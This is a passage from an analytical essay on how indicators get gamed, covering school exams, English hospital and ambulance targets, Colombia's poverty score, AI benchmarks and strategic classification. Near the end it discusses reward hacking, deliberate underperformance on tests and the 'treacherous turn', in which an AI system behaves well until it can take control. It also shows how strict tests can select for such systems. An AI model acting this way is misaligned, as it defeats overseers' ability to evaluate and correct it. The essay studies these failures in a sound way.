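In this example, a score of 65 is 2.3 times as common as 64, but the real ratios were much larger. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's education school, reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that, between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff. These made up about 6% of all core-subject exams. Teachers at every school did this to some extent, raising 24% of such scores at a school near the bottom of the range and almost 60% at one near the top.

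Pass rates counted in both federal and city school ratings, but Dee and colleagues found that neither these ratings nor performance pay could explain the manipulation. They think many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. If so, teachers were responding to the stakes for pupils, which is consistent with treating teacher and pupil as one player in the strategic classification game.

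Having a score raised by a teacher made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for an advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues suggest that some pupils moved on without a solid grounding in the basic course, which they would have had to learn if they had failed. For those pupils, corrupting the indicator also corrupted the process it was meant to monitor. It's harder to call the raised score a harm for a pupil who would otherwise have dropped out.

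### Did pupils learn more?

Accountability may lead some teachers to cheat and others to teach better, so inflated marks do not show whether accountability raises learning. To distinguish real gains from cheating, researchers need a test that nobody has a reason to game.

Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, measured achievement with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test taken by samples of American pupils that has no consequences for their schools. The No Child Left Behind law, which took effect in the 2002–03 school year, required every state to test pupils annually and judge schools by the results. Some states had already done this for years, so the law changed less for them. If accountability raises learning, scores should have risen above their earlier trend mainly in the other states.

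By 2007, fourth-grade mathematics scores, for children of nine or ten, had risen by 0.23 standard deviations more in states without earlier accountability than in states that had introduced it in 1997. That difference would move an average pupil up to about the 59th percentile. Gains were especially large among the lowest-scoring pupils. In eighth-grade mathematics the estimate was 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from no effect, and Dee and Jacob found no clear effect on fourth-grade reading.

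The result depends on the assumption that both groups of states would have stayed on their earlier trends without the law. This is more believable for mathematics than for reading, where scores had moved up and down before the law. The test also can't measure what pupils lost in subjects it didn't cover. Jacob and Levitt cite other studies in which schools moved time away from untested subjects, placed more children in special education, suspended disruptive pupils during the testing period, and fed children more calories on test days.

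American schools gamed their tests, but in at least one subject and age group they also taught more, as shown by a clear gain on a test without stakes. That one gain is enough to refute the strongest reading of Campbell's law, in which heavy use of an indicator always leaves the activity worse than before.

### Waiting for an English hospital

In 2001 the English government began rating each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) from zero to three stars. Waiting times carried the most weight in the rating. Twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. The longest permitted wait for planned treatment also fell, from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a health economics research organisation.

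*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports large improvements in the official figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had been waiting more than a year for planned treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which published star ratings.

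Bevan and Hood asked how reliable these figures were, since many came from the trusts that the government was judging. Official records for 2004–05 showed 96% of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had left within four hours. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but they had no target to meet. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter, though by less than the records indicated.

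Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier investigation had found that nine trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting almost 6,000 patients' records, though in some of those cases junior staff had merely followed a wrong procedure.

Other tactics left the record accurate. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of treating them within four hours of arrival, so those ambulances could not answer other calls.

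The worst case was an eye department that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this count is probably too low. This is process corruption with little or no falsification, because the reported waiting times for new patients could have been entirely accurate even though the way the hospital improved them damaged the goal.

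Bevan and Hood concluded that, without a systematic audit, nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) approached the question by comparing England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but not the target regime. Suppose the share of patients waiting more than six months falls from 30% to 15% in England, and from 30% to 25% in Scotland. The estimated effect of the targets is then a fall of 10 percentage points, assuming that the English share would have fallen by 5 points without them, as Scotland's did.

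"Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?" (Propper et al., 2008) compares England, which penalized hospital managers for missing waiting-time targets, with Scotland, which did not adopt that regime. It found that the regime reduced the share of patients waiting more than six, nine and twelve months. The estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but England did better with both. Checking the unpublished data was important because Scotland's published figures left out many patients who were waiting.

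The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that the number of waits shorter than the limit also fell, although the policy did not focus on them. If hospitals had merely moved patients from just above the limit to just below it, the number of waits slightly under the limit should have risen. Data on individual English hospitals also show no apparent decline in other aspects of care, though national averages could easily miss a decline that affected only 25 eye patients.

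These studies rely largely on waiting times that hospitals recorded themselves. But deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts seems too rare to account for a fall of this size across England. The evidence fits a real fall in waiting times that hospitals exaggerated and that left some patients worse off.

### Eight minutes for an ambulance

We can better estimate how much of an improvement was false in the case of the ambulance service. Its main target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Ambulance services in Wales also had to meet this target in 2001, but only England used it in star ratings.

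*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that the number of English services meeting the target for reaching urgent calls within eight minutes rose from three in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05. In Wales, the share of these calls reached in time stayed below 60%. English services had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls and made virtually no progress on reaching them in that time.

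When ambulance response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls slightly unevenly after its peak, with no sudden change at eight minutes. In about a third of the English services, the health inspectorate found an odd bulge, step or spike there. To test for tampering, it used the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. If the prediction is 900 calls and only 500 are recorded, staff have probably recorded about 400 of the slower calls as taking less than eight minutes.

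The inspectorate estimated that even the most blatant alterations improved a service's result by at most 6%, whereas results had risen by up to 20% since 1999. By that estimate, alterations explain at most 6 of the 20 points in a service with the largest gain. Part of the rest came from ordinary management. The service in Essex, for example, bought new vehicles and matched its staffing better to the times when people called.

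The 6% limit covers only altered times. Each service also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues downgraded calls they could not reach in time. The inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once, so unlike the altered times, which are documented gaming, most of the reclassification remains a suspicion. The suspicion became more plausible when an audit prompted by whistle-blowers in 2006 found that six of the 31 services had failed to record their response times accurately, and that some had changed a call's urgency afterwards to suit the time achieved.

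Even an accurately recorded response time is only a proxy for survival. The government expected the target to save up to 1,800 lives a year, based on the relation between speed and survival before anyone's job depended on meeting the eight-minute target. The star ratings did not include survival, so they can't confirm that this relation still held. Staff commonly complained to the inspectorate that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure.

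Despite all this, Bevan (2009) answered "No" to the question in his title, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* His judgement is useful because he co-authored both studies of gaming and so knew how much gaming there was.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began interviewing households and giving each one a poverty score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for poorer families. A family below the threshold, usually 47 in cities, could get subsidised health insurance and other benefits. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied the scores in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011).

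The study found that at first, some local politicians only timed the interviews to suit local elections. Soon after the government gave local officials the formula for the score, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at the threshold of 47, with far more families just inside it than just outside. There is no reason for actual poverty to change abruptly at that score. The break was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians seeking votes contributed to it, as well as families seeking insurance.

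A break of this kind reveals only part of the manipulation. If an official moves a family from 49 to 46, there is one family too few above the line and one too many below it. If the official instead moves families from all over the upper range and spreads them evenly over the lower range, there may be no visible break. Looking for a break works because people tend to change a number by just enough to cross the line, as the theory of strategic classification predicts when bigger lies are harder or riskier.

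Manipulation of the metric caused indicator corruption in Colombia's score. This almost inevitably harmed the programme itself, which exists to help the poor, because some of its money went to people who were not poor enough to qualify.

### AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Companies advertise their scores, and customers use them to choose products. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Benchmarks have therefore become indicators in Campbell's sense and are under heavy pressure.

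The best-documented distortion concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

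Publishing only the best-scoring of several versions can inflate a score even if no vote is false. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each one's score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have reflected a real advantage. The rest would have come from random error, which is regressional failure. A company can make this failure worse by choosing which scores to publish, much as a teaching contractor can by choosing which children to accept.

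Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%. A company with more of this data can train its models on the kinds of questions visitors ask and the answers they like. Such training may make a chatbot more useful in general, or only better at the Arena.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*).

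Branford and Kraft's next example is weaker. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and kept its role secret until it announced a high score for its o3 model. It had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That claim is too strong, because they offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, though the arrangement gave it a motive and an opportunity to do so, which is a good reason to want a separate test. They also report an assumption that developers choose training examples to resemble SWE-Bench, a test of programming, but acknowledge that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

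Reviews of the literature do not fill this gap. Eriksson and colleagues gathered about 100 works from 2014 to 2024 and list gaming among the systemic flaws of benchmarks. But they chose works that criticise benchmarks, so their collection, like Campbell's anecdotes, cannot show how common gaming is. They also raise the possibility that developers can program a model to do deliberately badly on a test, which has no counterpart in the school studies. A company would normally want a high score, but it may prefer a low one if a high score makes a regulator impose extra duties.

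AI safety benchmarks can be flawed even before anyone games them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known dangers and 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

They illustrate the difference between a score and real exposure with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using the formula

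exposure = (1 − share of harmful requests refused) × how common such requests are

The model refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful content, and such requests made up 0.14% of a sample of real conversations. Multiplying the share it did not refuse by the share of conversations gives an exposure of about 7 in 100,000. For sexual content, the model refused 84.8% of test requests, and such requests made up 5.93% of the sample, so the exposure is about 900 in 100,000. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but that figure does not follow from its own formula. The refusal rates differ by about 10 percentage points, while the exposures differ by a factor of about 130.

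Suppose a company can raise one of these refusal rates by 4 points, and a benchmark weights the two categories equally. Either improvement adds the same amount to the score, but on these figures the improvement for sexual content prevents about 40 times as many unwanted answers. An honest company trying to raise its score may therefore work on the category where improvement prevents fewer unwanted answers. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics encourage gaming and cite both Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, but they measured the design of the tests, not how companies respond to them.

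### When distortion is large, and when real gains come with it

The evidence covers some kinds of failure much better than others.

| Case | What people did | Campbell's effect | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago tests | Supplied or corrected answers | Indicator | Adversarial: changed the metric |
| New York exams | Raised near-miss marks | Indicator, and process for some pupils | Adversarial: changed the metric |
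| English eye department | Delayed follow-up appointments | Process | Adversarial, by a causal route that harmed the goal |
| English ambulances | Changed recorded times | Indicator | Adversarial: changed the metric |
| Colombian poverty score | Lowered families' scores | Indicator | Adversarial: changed the metric |
| Chatbot Arena | Published the best of many scores | Indicator | Adversarial use of a regressional error |

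Changing the metric is the most common failure in the table, probably because it is the easiest to detect. False numbers often produce a spike or an odd string of answers, but a neglected patient or a dropped history lesson doesn't show up in the data that the decision-maker collects. The table also has no clear case of extremal failure. This doesn't mean that process corruption and extremal failure are rare.

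The amounts of distortion are also hard to compare. New York's 40% is a share of near-misses only, so it can't be compared directly with Chicago's 4% or 5%. Teachers raised about 6% of all New York exams, while on any single Chicago test between 1.1% and 2.1% of classes appeared to have cheated. Part of the remaining difference may be that scores were easier to raise in New York, where teachers marked essays and could find one more point by reading generously, than in Chicago, where they had to tamper with a multiple-choice test.

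Jacob and Levitt could examine such differences directly within Chicago, where the test was the same for everyone. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Classes with pupils from more than one grade were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating, presumably because the teacher would have to falsify two different tests. Teachers also had more motive to cheat when more of their pupils' scores counted officially, and cheating was about 20% more likely when that share was 10 percentage points higher.

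Control over the record seems to matter at least as much as the stakes. New York's exams remained important to pupils in 2012, but the manipulation disappeared once teachers from other schools marked them. Dee and colleagues also mention a scheme in Israel that paid teachers for results without affecting manipulation, so high stakes do not always produce it. In southern Italy, researchers attributed false scores in small classes to teachers avoiding the work of copying out answer sheets properly, a motive that did not depend on rewards for high scores.

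Whether a target also brings real gains depends partly on whether the people under pressure to meet it can improve what it measures. An ambulance service can buy vehicles and change its shifts, and a teacher can teach more mathematics, but a Colombian official handling a family's poverty form has no honest way to make the family eligible. In the causal version of strategic classification, the ambulance service and the teacher can respond by improving or by gaming, while the official can only game the form.

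Having such a route isn't enough, however. Welsh ambulance managers could have made the same changes as their English colleagues, but a national audit found that they had mostly failed to. Bevan and Hamblin think fear of being publicly shamed by a bad rating drove the English managers to act, and also led some of them to falsify their figures. If they are right, a measure that gives people no reason to cheat probably gives them little reason to improve.

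## What protects an indicator: better rules or better institutions

A decision-maker who wants the improvement without the cheating needs to protect the number. In strategic classification, the decision-maker does this by designing a rule that anticipates how people will respond to it. Campbell expected the protection to come from the people who collect and check the number, such as outside evaluators and rival watchers. A field experiment in Kenya tested a rule designed to anticipate responses, and another in India tested a change in who does the checking.

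### A rule that allows for gaming

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these. Financial regulations prevented them from lending money, so they paid rewards instead. In Nairobi, 1,557 people installed the app, which recorded their calls, texts and other activity and offered them a new "challenge" each week.

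In some weeks the app paid people a flat amount, which showed how they used their phones when the payment didn't depend on it. In other weeks it rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, so they could attribute changes in phone use to the reward.

They assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount a costs a person ½ca². A reward of β per action then produces β/c extra actions, so they could calculate c from the size of the response. By their estimates, a reward of one cent per action leads a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week, make 2 extra calls or receive 0.9 extra calls. Costs also varied between people, with someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th.

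The ordinary rule uses the weights that best predict income from phone use in the flat-rate weeks. The adjusted rule uses the weights that best predict income from how people would use their phones in response to those weights. This resembles Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure, except that some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. When some people game the rule more than others, this adds noise, and the adjusted rule reduces that noise by relying less on behaviours that are easy to change.

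| Effect on the payment, in cents | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0 | −0.12 |

The ordinary rule's penalty on sent texts would lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer a week, compared with about 3 fewer under the adjusted rule's smaller penalty.

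In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to predict that they had a high income, high intelligence or some other trait. Some participants saw only which trait the app would reward. Others also saw the weights and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical payment error, averaged over all the traits.

| Rule | Weights hidden | Weights shown |
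|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. When people saw the adjusted rule, its error was only 9.3% higher than the hidden ordinary rule's, or 11% higher than the hidden adjusted rule's. For income alone, the difference in error between the two published rules was small enough to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that anticipating gaming helps, but phone use was a poor proxy for income to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation, and the adjustment does not fix that.

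The costs may not need to be very precise. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the published ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64, but still produced a better rule. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tried costs based on survey respondents' guesses about how Kenyans would react. In simulations, using these guesses gave most of the benefit of using measured costs when predicting income, but none when predicting intelligence.

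The usual alternative is to retrain the rule as people adapt. In one simulation with very strong gaming, the ordinary rule's squared error was 4,198 once people responded. With successive retraining, the error went to 1,491, then 4,215, then 1,488, compared with 6.9 for the adjusted rule.

### Keeping the rule secret

In Kenya, hiding the weights worked better than publishing them, even with the adjusted rule. Participants who couldn't see the weights mostly guessed wrong, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. But they had little chance to learn, because the researchers never gave anyone a hidden challenge for a trait after showing them the weights for it.

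Outside experiments, people do learn how decisions are made. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. After the formula for Colombia's poverty score leaked to Colombian officials, manipulation of the score amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

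Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as a rule's error when people have to guess the rule, minus its error when they know the rule. The earlier admissions example shows how this price can become large. Applicants with scores of at least 5 are qualified, everyone will raise their score by up to two points to get in, and the authority sets the bar at 7 to allow for this.

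Suppose the authority hides the bar, which is 7, and applicants think it is 6.8. Those who start between 4.8 and 6.8 raise their scores to 6.8 and fail. Those between 6.8 and 7 think they are already in and do nothing. The authority therefore rejects every qualified applicant who started between 5 and 7, a fifth of the pool, even though only 2% of the pool started between the imagined bar and the real one. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants think the bar is 7.2, only those between 5 and 5.2 lose their places, because they believe they can't reach it.

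In Ghalme and colleagues' model, everyone whose result changes because of secrecy goes from acceptance to rejection. Some of these rejections correct mistakes, but there can't be more corrections than there were errors under the public rule. If secrecy changes the result for 10% of people and the public rule was wrong about 3%, then at least 7% of people are newly misjudged and at most 3% have a mistake corrected. Secrecy therefore always reduces accuracy when it changes the result for more than twice as many people as the public rule was wrong about.

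Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants learned the rule from a few other people's results, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096 results. When applicants had few results to learn from, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the good applicants whom the public rule would have accepted. People with few contacts on the site would suffer most. One simulated user would have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and lost the loan.

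The two studies reach different conclusions about secrecy partly because they use different kinds of rule. The lender's high bar depends on good applicants gaming correctly, so their mistakes do harm. The Kenyan app had no bar to reach, and its weights didn't depend on anyone gaming. Gaming was also harder for some Kenyan participants than for others, so informed gaming made the data noisier. A decision-maker who wants secrecy should at least avoid combining it with a bar that only informed people can clear.

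Secrecy causes a further problem if the decision-maker keeps changing the rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, people can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes more mistakes than with a public rule, by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) or k, depending on the situation. The first factor is 10 when γ is 0.9, and k is the number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same final features. Longer memories lead to more mistakes because people keep responding to rules that the decision-maker has already corrected.

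These are worst-case results for a decision-maker who is still learning. They also assume that a perfect rule exists. A decision-maker who used that rule from the start and never changed it would make no mistakes, even if the rule were kept secret.

Secrecy also keeps people from improving in response to a rule. In the earlier insurance example, rewarding car ownership made customers drive more carefully, but only because they knew about the reward. A rule that uses causes of the outcome loses much of its value if nobody knows what it rewards. A rejected borrower who can't see the rule also can't check whether the lender applied it properly. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, so some decision-makers can't choose full secrecy.

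### Changing the measure

Manheim suggests ways to make a metric harder to game, including using several metrics, adding randomness, keeping the metric secret and choosing it after people have acted. He supports these methods with examples but does not test them. The table lists them, and his suggestion to set a standard instead of rewarding ever higher values, with the matching failures from the taxonomy.

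| Proposal | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several metrics | Regressional failure, if their errors are independent, and neglect of unmeasured work | Any trick that works on all of them |
| Random choice of metric or weights | Adversarial failure, because gaming one metric pays less | Weights that fit the goal less well, and rewards that seem unfair |
| Secret metric | Adversarial failure, until people work it out | Leaks, and little guidance for people who don't understand the goal |
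| Metric chosen afterwards | Adversarial failure, because the decision-maker can drop a gamed metric | Favouritism by whoever chooses, and late feedback |
| A standard to meet, with no reward beyond it | Extremal failure | Cheating just below the standard, and complacency above it |

Choosing at random which test counts can favour real learning over memorising tricks. Suppose passing the test that counts is worth 1 to a pupil. Memorising tricks for one test takes effort equivalent to 0.6, while proper study takes 0.9 and prepares the pupil for any test. If the pupil knows which test will count, tricks bring a net gain of 0.4 and study only 0.1. Now suppose pupils sit two tests and the authority draws lots afterwards to decide which one counts. A pupil who memorises tricks for one test now loses 0.1 on average, and one who does so for both loses 0.2, while one who studies still gains 0.1.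 But if a pupil can cheat on both tests with an effort of 0.6, the lottery makes no difference.

Choosing the metric afterwards gives the decision-maker a lot of discretion. Manheim would limit this by leaving only part of the metric, such as the weights, open and by having someone without a stake make the choice. The decision-maker could also announce in advance that a random draw will make the choice.

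None of these proposals corrects a mistaken belief about causes. In one of Manheim's examples, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for questions. Pupils then ask questions that disrupt the lesson. Randomising the marks would reduce pointless questions but wouldn't make them useful. To avoid such mistakes, Manheim recommends working out how the metric relates to the goal before using it, and imagining how people will game it.

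A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites a rule that capped the hours airline crews could work. Airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible, and may now work them harder than they did before the rule.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Using several metrics is the most popular of these remedies, and Campbell favoured it too. Manheim points out that the metrics may still cover only part of what matters. If an authority gives equal weight to reading and arithmetic and measures nothing else, science, art and physical education count for nothing.

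The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem, the *multitask model*, in 1991. In a simple version, a teacher divides effort between work that raises test results and work that nobody measures, such as encouraging curiosity. Let a and h be the changes in tested and untested work compared with what the teacher would do without a bonus. These changes cost the teacher

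½a² + ½h² + kah

where k, between 0 and 1, is how much more of one kind of work raises the cost of doing more of the other. A bonus of b for each unit of a leads the teacher to choose

a = b/(1 − k²) and h = −kb/(1 − k²)

The bonus therefore increases tested work and reduces untested work whenever k is above zero. If a unit of tested work is worth 1 to the authority and a unit of untested work is worth v, the bonus that maximises total value minus the teacher's costs is

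b = 1 − kv

The table shows the results when k is 0.5.

| Bonus | Tested work | Untested work | Net gain if v = 1 | Net gain if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.67 | −0.33 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |

If the two kinds of work are equally valuable, a bonus of 0.5 is best, and a bonus of 1 is no better than none. If untested work is worth twice as much as tested work, any bonus does harm. The teacher doesn't cheat in this model, and every test result is accurate. In the full model, people also dislike risk, so the best bonus is smaller when test results depend partly on luck. Holmström and Milgrom also showed that a fixed salary can be best when the unmeasured work is essential, each hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other, and people do some work without a bonus.

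A second indicator solves the problem only if it covers what the first left out. Suppose there are three subjects and k is 0.5 between each pair. A bonus of b for the first subject reduces work on each of the others by 0.5b. If the authority adds an equal bonus for the second subject, work on the third falls by another 0.5b. Adding metrics therefore helps the subjects they cover but can reduce work on the rest.

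Extra indicators can fail in other ways. Niehaus and others, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that using more poverty indicators can direct benefits less accurately when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. Björkegren and colleagues also cite an Indonesian study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

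This supports using several indicators for evaluation, as Campbell had in mind, more than using them for management. A measure with no bonus attached doesn't draw effort away from other work unless staff treat it as a target anyway, as Ridgway warned.

In the model, a strong bonus is right when kv is small, which happens if the indicator covers nearly everything that matters or if the tasks hardly compete. An authority would need to estimate both k and v, but v concerns work it doesn't measure.

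### Who checks the number

Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to get private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo and colleagues explain in a summary of the research that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors therefore cleared at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the limit.

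Duflo and colleagues tested a reform that changed auditors' incentives but not the pollution limits. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later received extra pay for accuracy. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed their audits because of false readings. The researchers also found that plants under the new system cut their pollution.

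This is the strongest evidence here for Campbell's answer, because the better checks improved both the indicator and the activity it measures. A plant that could no longer rely on a false report had more reason to reduce its emissions. The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, since the plants received all the parts at once. The reform also depends on the technicians who repeat the measurements, and someone could try to bribe them too.

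A cleverer rule would probably not have worked in Gujarat. If the regulator had lowered the limit to allow for false readings, an auditor willing to write down any number the plant wanted could have written a lower one. Strategic classification works only when dishonest changes are very difficult or risky, and here they were hardly either. Independent auditors and repeated measurements made them more so. Exam marking in New York improved for a similar reason when teachers from other schools took it over.

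In the Kenyan experiment, the app logged phone use automatically, so the record was already hard to falsify. Participants who wanted to look richer had to make calls or stop sending texts. The remaining problem was how much weight to give each behaviour, and a better rule could help with that.

To protect the patients who lost their sight at its eye department, the English hospital needed a measure of delayed follow-up appointments, or less pressure to meet the target for new patients. Neither a better rule nor an honest auditor would have prevented the harm, because it didn't depend on false figures.

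## Which failures matter most for AI safety

AI developers rely on proxies too. A company that wants a chatbot to give good answers, or a programming agent to write correct code, trains it to raise a score. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries many actions, a *grader* (usually another program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score is M, and the company's goal is G. A system is *reward hacking* when it scores well in ways its designers did not want.

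Training on a score shapes what an AI system tends to do, so a company that chooses a bad score may end up with a different system. This differs from a bad school test, which leaves a city with the same teachers. Researchers disagree about which of the four failures is most dangerous for AI.

### Good behaviour until the system has power

Garrabrant considered adversarial failure very difficult to avoid, even in theory. One example is the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system does what people want while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to take control. Here G is that the system always does what people want, and M is that it does so during training. The system has some other aim, and whatever that aim is, the system can best pursue it by behaving well until nobody can stop it. Its good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later.

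A stricter safety test can increase the share of treacherous systems among those that pass. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 1 in 100 candidate systems is treacherous, and that these always pass the company's test because they can predict what it checks for. If half of the honest systems also pass, about 2% of the passing systems are treacherous. If the test is so strict that only 1 in 100 honest systems passes, the treacherous share rises to about half.

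Garrabrant suggested two limited remedies. The first is to keep the proxy secret, which might work against ordinary people but probably not against a superintelligent system. The second is to choose a very simple proxy and pursue it so hard that an adversary has no room to influence the result. For example, a plan to reach Mars as fast as possible may leave no time for a detour that serves somebody else's aims. But it may also involve acceleration that would kill the passengers, which is an extremal failure, and Garrabrant said this was not a good plan.

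Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example of causal failure. In 2017 most AI systems did not act in settings where it could matter, and Garrabrant thought the ones that did could easily avoid it.

### Serious harm without an adversary

Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that the three non-adversarial failures are especially important in the short term, because an AI system could do great damage by accident. He grants that adversarial failure is "arguably more important", though in very different ways.

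He regards regressional and extremal failure as mistakes that developers know in principle how to avoid. They can limit how hard a system optimises, let people keep correcting the metric, and check the results before the system enters unfamiliar conditions. Causal failure worries him more, for three reasons.

One is that working out causes is hard, and he doesn't expect AI to change that. He describes the general problem as NP-hard, but says that computational complexity is not his field and that he is unsure how fundamental this obstacle is.

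Tests also tend to miss causal mistakes. Designers usually give a system only actions whose effects they understand and test it in simple artificial worlds. The mistakes should therefore appear once a system can act freely in a complicated world, and some may take a long time to become obvious.

Finally, safeguards can depend on the same mistaken beliefs. Suppose the planner who killed the birds had been told to choose a plan with few side effects. Killing them would still have seemed acceptable, because the planner didn't know that the birds ate other pests. A person who approved the plan based on its predicted results would have missed the problem too.

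One reader objected that a well-designed AI system would know about this risk and act cautiously when unsure. Manheim replied that learning what causes what, while disturbing the world as little as possible, is another hard problem. But he allowed that a system might be able to recognise where its understanding was poor and take extra care there.

Another reader suggested making the system explain how its plan would raise the proxy. If the goal is happiness and the proxy is the score on an online questionnaire, a person can reject a plan to hack the questionnaire without understanding the hack. This seems a good defence against crude manipulation, but as Manheim pointed out, it requires people who understand the domain, and it would not have saved the birds.

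### A dog that presses the barometer

In 2020 Ashton built a small example of the causal failure that Garrabrant could not find. A simulated dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. It can see a barometer but not the air pressure. In each period it can go out with a coat, go out without one, wait, or press a button that sets the barometer to "high" without affecting the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
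| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

Waiting or pressing the button carries a penalty of 1. High pressure brings sun and low pressure brings rain, each 90% of the time, so the barometer is right 90% of the time. In the first experiment, the pressure in each period is independent of the pressure in earlier periods.

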